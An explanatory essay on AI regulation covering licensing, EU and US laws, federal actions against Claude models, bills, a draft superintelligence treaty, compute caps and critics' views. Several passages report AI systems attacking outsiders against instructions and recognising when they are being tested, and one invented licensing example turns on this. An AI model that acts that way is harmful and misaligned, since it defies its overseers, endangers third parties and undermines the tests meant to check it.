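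When training ends, the company asks to use the model internally and then sell it. The rules require good evidence that the model will attack outsiders in fewer than one in 500 tasks of a certain kind. In 2,000 tests it attacks six times, so the company retrains it. It then attacks in none of the next 2,000 tests, which by the formula above suggests a rate of at most 0.15%, under the limit of 0.2%. But in 1,400 of those tests, the model's written reasoning includes the possibility that it is in a test. Only the other 600 are good evidence of how it would behave in real use, and 600 tests without an attack can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which is above the limit.

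The regulator refuses and publishes its reasons. The company can appeal to a court, or it can design tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests and then reapply. In the meantime, it must keep the model secure and unreleased.

Nobody has shown that this model is dangerous, and it may be safe. Licensing would sometimes delay good models, and officials might be too cautious because the public would blame them more for a disaster than for a delayed cure. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) adds that licensing can become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from newcomers. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Exempting small developers would help, but it wouldn't stop the largest companies from influencing the standards.

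### Red lines

A red line bans a particular use or behaviour of AI, whatever its benefits. A law might ban governments from letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, or ban developers from building a hidden loyalty into a model. These rules are well suited to the dangers of automated war and coups. They also leave officials little discretion to abuse.

Red lines work better for what people do than for what models do. A general can obey a ban on automated launch decisions. But if a law bans models from copying themselves without permission or disabling their monitoring, a developer can comply only if it can predict and control its model's behaviour, and Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after AISI told it not to. Legislators would have to choose between punishing violations afterwards, which makes the red line a kind of liability, and requiring proof in advance that a model will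 never cross it. No developer can offer such proof today, so strictly enforcing that requirement would stop frontier development.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to meeting all four tests. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

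But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, and they do most of the testing themselves. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so a company could run dangerous experiments on a model it never sold in Europe. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, but none of the bans concerns loss of control.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All three make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

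The Illinois audits are compliance audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether companies meet the standards they set for themselves. None of the three states can block a model.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two Claude models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for examining frontier models. Scribner reports that the system can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president couldn't have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

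Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch.

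*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The government did issue a binding refusal to a company, but it did so after release and without a public standard. In the invented example, by contrast, the company knew which limit it had missed and how to try again. In August the administration finished its rules for examining models and kept them secret.

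The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. The worry is more than theoretical because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

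### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments at the White House. Duball reports that they promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to stop models from hacking other systems, and to submit to outside audits and review by an independent board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

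According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed that each would form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor who found something alarming could tell the company's board, but nobody would have to act on it.

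### Bills before Congress

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties that is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Its duties grow with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo annual audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would have to give a licensed verifier ongoing access to their records.

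A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did in June.

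The power to suspend internal use is important because the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen before release. But the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. That sets a low bar for sudden disasters but leaves out gradual disempowerment. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that expects to cure cancer could use that test to defend a considerable risk of extinction. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold, but the summary doesn't mention any power to lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation. A bill text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defines frontier models by what they can do, which avoids that problem.

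The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The September coalition opposes trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. For people worried about extinction, this trade might be worthwhile because no state can suspend a model. It would be a poor trade if Congress removed the emergency powers but kept the ban on state rules.

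Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release, subject to challenge in court, but that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

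Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test the most powerful models. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for not complying (Legisletter). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would give the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release. Its minimum fine is $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk), or about $37 million a year, which a leading company might simply pay. The Framework (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face breach. It would require a shutdown control that a person can operate, which helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

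The table applies the four tests to the main laws, commitments and bills.

| Measure | Binds companies | Applies before harm | Outside check | Power to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly; companies do most of the testing | Yes, within the EU market |
| California and New York laws | Yes (New York from 2027) | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois law | Yes, from 2027 | Yes | From 2028, against the company's own plan | No |
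| June 2026 executive order | No | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Yes | Partly; they came after release | Yes, by officials | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Yes | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a company refuses testing |
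| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bills face powerful opponents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and that Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz's objection alone blocked another AI safety bill when Warner tried to pass it without a vote in late September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

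Even the FRONTIER Act would probably let the model in the invented example go ahead. The model's testers had found too little evidence that it was safe. That is enough to refuse a licence, but an emergency order requires imminent danger, which they hadn't found.

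## Proposals to slow or prohibit superintelligence

Under a licensing system, a company can go ahead once it has shown that its model is safe enough. Many existential-risk researchers doubt that any company could show this for a superintelligence, because nobody knows what evidence would be sufficient. They want governments to slow or stop work toward superintelligence until someone does.

### Pacing, pauses, moratoria and bans

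Pacing means that several companies or countries jointly slow frontier development without stopping it. In a conditional pause, work continues at full speed until an agreed trigger, such as a model reaching a certain level of hacking skill, and then stops until developers have dealt with the danger. Pachocki's proposed limits on how well models predict text would amount to a series of such pauses. A moratorium needs no trigger and lasts until stated conditions are met. A permanent ban has no planned end.

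A conditional pause and a moratorium might stop the same work, but they put the burden of proof on different people. Someone has to show that the trigger has occurred before a conditional pause begins, or that restarting is safe before a moratorium ends. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so if these decisions depend on test results, a pause might start too late and a moratorium might never end. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

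Permanent bans have little support even among pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

### Two public statements

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

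Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it only requires adequate safety measures for a dangerous technology. It is a moratorium as defined above, but his point is fair, because governments already require the same of new medicines. The second condition goes further, because it would keep a superintelligence illegal if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. This makes sense for people who fear disempowerment as well as extinction.

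The institute released an American opinion poll at the same time. In it, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Someone can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence, so that conclusion doesn't follow, and the 64% figure is the better guide to public opinion.

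In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It leaves open whether development should actually be slowed. It argues that companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to slow them all together.

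| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; the prohibition would start immediately | A later decision that the signatories don't describe |
| Scope | Development of AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | The frontier of automated AI development |
| End | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Not specified |

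The request is modest, which helps explain why the signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The wording covers a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

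Neither group explained how to recognise a project to build superintelligence before it succeeds. The Future of Life Institute has since named an activity that regulators could look for. In September 2026 its new president, Aguirre (2026), used *Statement* to call for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also wanted licensing before both development and release, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

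### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto, and a technical body would run it day to day.

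The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't test for that in advance, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
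| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. The EU's extra duties begin at 10^25 operations and the FRONTIER Act's at 10^26, and both allow development above those thresholds. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, so chatbots would remain available with roughly the same abilities.

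#### Registering the chips

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters. They would also have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

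The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a cluster would take to carry out 10^24 operations and how easily governments could find it.

| H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

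Mid-sized clusters are the most worrying because a cluster of a thousand chips might escape notice and could complete a banned training run in less than two weeks.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered facility.

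They would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work that operators had declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips. Reliable monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop.

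#### Limits on research

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers spread training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts of this research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". American and Chinese officials would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Enforcement is more feasible because few people are involved. The leading companies employed only about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred of them were critical to building frontier models.

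#### Inspections and enforcement

If a country suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member countries.

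Punishment would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, including in countries that had never joined. It would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters.

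A nuclear-armed country probably would not accept an airstrike because of such a promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They also cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They want the threat of force stated openly so that countries know the consequences of cheating, but the threat is credible mainly against weak countries.

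#### Stages, ending and costs

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The fifth stage would be for solving alignment and related problems, such as unemployment and concentrated power. In the sixth, the world would build superintelligence.

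The treaty is a moratorium, though it might last for decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single project under global supervision.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there was no political will to adopt the treaty in 2025 and that it would have large drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and the treaty could give authoritarian governments new tools.

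### How a compute cap wears out

A cap on training compute weakens as researchers find ways to get more from each operation. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a fixed cap of *C* operations buys as much after *t* years as

C × g^t

operations buy today. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold improvement a year. The table compares that with sixfold improvement.

| Years after the cap begins | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
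|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times as much | 6 times as much |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |

At the sixfold rate, it would take about two years and seven months for a run of 10^24 operations to match what a run of 10^26 can do today. At the threefold rate, it would take just over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold.

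Regulators could lower the cap every year, but they would also have to lower the threshold for registering chips. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to less than half a chip to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to look for home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research as well, because a cap alone would only work temporarily.

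Evidence from Anthropic suggests that existing compute thresholds are too high. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss quite capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

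The disclosure worried people who were relying on chip tracking. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed treaties, including Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A makes new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another participant replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, which might have needed several times as much computation. That is a reasonable correction, and a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would still be far above the treaty's limit. But a third participant also seems right that if good models need less computation than people thought, secret projects are easier and a pause can't safely last as long.

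### Measuring the pace in other ways

Pachocki's limits would use pretraining loss instead of training compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more capable.

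Larsen and Dean would instead limit how companies divide their computing power. In their example, a company cuts the share it devotes to improving its models from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would log every job its chips ran, and auditors would check the logs. Larsen and Dean think companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

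Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and check the figures. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they require much more trust in companies' records, and rival governments would find them harder to verify than a building full of chips.

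### Rivals and secret projects

The most common objection is that China would carry on if the United States stopped, which is largely correct if the halt is unilateral. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

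Supporters of the treaty reply that China has the same reason to stop, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill Chinese people too. This argument works only if leaders in both countries believe that. At the United Nations in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. Existential-risk researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Christiano wants American companies to protect their secrets first, so that they have a lead and can use the time for safety work, whereas the treaty would give up that lead from the start.

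Secret projects are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Just 1,000 of these chips would be enough for the 12-day run in the table. But a serious attempt at superintelligence would need far more than one such run, as well as hundreds of experts whose disappearance foreign intelligence services might notice. Verification should therefore work fairly well against large projects, though Scher and colleagues admit that it is weak against a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea.

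The treaty also has a gap that has grown since August 2025. It concentrates on training because existing models didn't then seem able to do much to advance AI research. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. People who can keep running models like these on chips the treaty allows could use them to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues foresaw this, and wrote that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive, so the delay has already made their proposal harder to carry out.

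### A sudden jump after a pause

A pause might also make the eventual transition to superintelligence more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years while research continues and algorithms become six times as efficient each year. The first run after the pause would be equivalent to a run with 36 times as much computing power before it, or more if chip production had continued. Developers would go straight from familiar models to one far more capable than any they had tested.

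This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training. The treaty addresses it by also restricting research and letting the Executive Council limit chip production. Governments could also raise the limits gradually. But the danger would return if the treaty collapsed, because countries would still have their chips and a reason to hurry. Larsen and Dean's plan has a similar weakness, since a company that had moved its chips to serving customers could move them back.

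Some opponents expect the reverse. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to recover. The two objections partly conflict, because if investment collapsed, there would be fewer new chips and ideas to use when the pause ended. Chips and ideas are more likely to accumulate during a short pause that investors expect to end, since a long one is more likely to drive investors away. People who think alignment needs decades would welcome a slow recovery.

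### Enforcement and state power

A government that can find every large cluster and question AI researchers about their work could use those powers for other purposes. Under the treaty, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. Either government could also refuse to lift the restrictions for reasons unrelated to safety. In the United States, the ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. The government claimed a similar power over nuclear information in 1979 but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that power violated free speech.

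Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict exports and keep some research secret. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight.

The comparison is strongest for people who think alignment might succeed, because a superintelligence that obeyed nobody wouldn't give its owners power. Those who consider alignment nearly impossible have to argue that preventing extinction justifies some risk of tyranny. Others who take extinction seriously may reasonably prefer weaker measures. Davidson and colleagues, for example, worry about small groups using AI to seize control of states, and a treaty that gathers the world's AI chips into government-monitored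 sites could help a government that later broke it.

The risk also depends on the measure. Limits on how companies use their computing power would require auditors and logs, while research bans would require officials to watch people, which is much easier to abuse and much harder to stop. But a long moratorium probably can't work without research bans, as the arithmetic of the cap shows.

### The lives that delay would cost

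Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish the field, now makes a careful case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it now gives people longer lives on average when

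(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cures. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When he lets safety improve over time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years. If safety research is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Never building superintelligence is the best choice in his model only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

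About 170,000 people die each day, so by a rough calculation a year's delay would mean at most 62 million more deaths, or 0.76% of the world's population. Each percentage point of extinction risk that a delay removes would therefore justify waiting at least 1.3 years. Removing a 20% risk entirely would justify a delay of about 26 years, and removing a 10% risk only about 13. Scher and colleagues argue repeatedly that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but if only people now alive count, a risk of that size can't justify a halt of several decades under the treaty.

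Their case is stronger than Bostrom's calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, which favors moving quickly. Bostrom also deliberately considers only existing people in this paper, and he cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count too. Yudkowsky and Soares can reject his conclusion without counting future generations, because they put the risk above his 97% limit.

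Supporters of a prohibition also hope to get many of the cures without superintelligence. The signatories whom Hardin quotes want AI tools for medicine and science, and the treaty makes exceptions for such tools. This could make waiting considerably less harmful, though nobody knows how much medical progress narrow tools could produce under a cap on general models.

Researchers who support a pause disagree about when it should begin. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers could study the actual system. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and because a system that can automate AI research would be much harder to control once it exists. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the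 best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, Bostrom's pause could be due within about a year. The tools that the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for in July don't yet exist.

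## The case for putting present harms first

Many critics who put present harms first consider the debate over pauses and treaties a mistake from the start. The best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), hold similar views.

### The harms they mean

In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru describes how AI entrenches bias and inequality because models learn from an internet that "represents hegemonic views". Critics also object to mass surveillance and to the low wages of people who sort violent and sexual material so models learn to avoid it. Others focus on war, and Gebru discussed the technology industry's part in Israel's campaign in Gaza in The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024).

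Some harms come from the industry's size. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and the journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! that local protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of them in 2025. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American copyright lawsuits over companies' training data. Butterick is a lawyer in eight of them, and his own writing was in the data. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, treats these issues as a contest over power. It wants a "zero-trust" policy that would require companies to show that their systems are safe instead of asking the public to believe them.

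A wrongful arrest in Detroit is one of the best-documented cases. In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Michigan State Police ran a frame of the security video through face-recognition software, which suggested an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security consultant, who picked out Williams although she had only watched the video and had never seen the thief in person. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his lawn in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

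Prosecutors later dropped the case. Robert Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000. It also promised that officers would stop arresting people based only on a face-recognition match.

Researchers had already warned about such software. In 2018 Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, an easier task than identifying someone. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

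The Detroit software did harm because it was unreliable, and people made every decision that led from its mistake to an arrest. Critics see the same pattern in much of the harm AI does now. The extinction argument hardly applies to these cases because it is about systems that are too capable.

Gebru's career helps explain her distrust of companies. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. According to Time, she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) interviewed her that month and asked Google to respond, but it declined. Whichever account is right, researchers inside a company, including the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on an employer that may not like what they find.

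Critics make four claims about the extinction debate, often together. They say that extinction is too speculative to guide policy, that talk of superintelligence advertises the products and shifts blame from companies to machines, that such talk invites regulatory capture, and that governments should enforce existing laws. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Whether extinction is too speculative

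Bender and Hanna write in their book that the evidence for the doom scenarios is "thin", or "even nonexistent". After Coxon's resignation, when frightened friends and relatives were asking them for reassurance, they repeated the passage in a reading list by Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. In an interview by Goodman (2026), *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, the technology journalist Paris Marx calls the fear a mix of "science fiction and delusion".

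Part of the complaint is about scientific standards. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research is "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers neglect basics such as good documentation and keeping test questions out of the training data. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions on similar grounds METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic commissioned the report, removed what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public version, and was about to sell shares. Outsiders can't check the estimate, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

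Butterick objects that the scenarios are "a vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic policies, but he accepts more of the argument than his tone suggests. In 2024 he predicted that failed alignment was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than "sci-fi-style malignant agency", and he now thinks events are starting to support that prediction. Existential-risk researchers mostly agree with him that failed alignment is the more likely cause.

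The word "nonexistent" was hard to defend by September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real developer. Bender and colleagues recommend an article by Salvaggio that rejects the idea of models escaping containment. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, though "escape" may well be a bad word for it. A critic can more fairly call the last steps of the extinction argument speculative, since no incident bears on them.

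### Hype and the shifting of blame

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" by marketing them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Bender and Hanna call people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin", because both believe a powerful, autonomous technology is inevitable.

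Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, borrows the phrase "doom marketing" from the journalist Brian Merchant for the idea that executives exaggerate what their technology can do, for good or ill, to attract investors and impress customers. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the story also gives them authority, since it presents superintelligence as inevitable and its builders as the only people who can keep everyone safe. In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru summarises the same message as a promise of utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

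The charge of exaggeration has weakened as the models have improved. AISI, which doesn't sell AI, found in its own tests that the models had become good at hacking. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, describes a declaration in which 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, accuse AI companies of rushing out results on famous open problems to show off their products. They object to the companies' conduct, and their complaint would make little sense if the products couldn't do mathematics.

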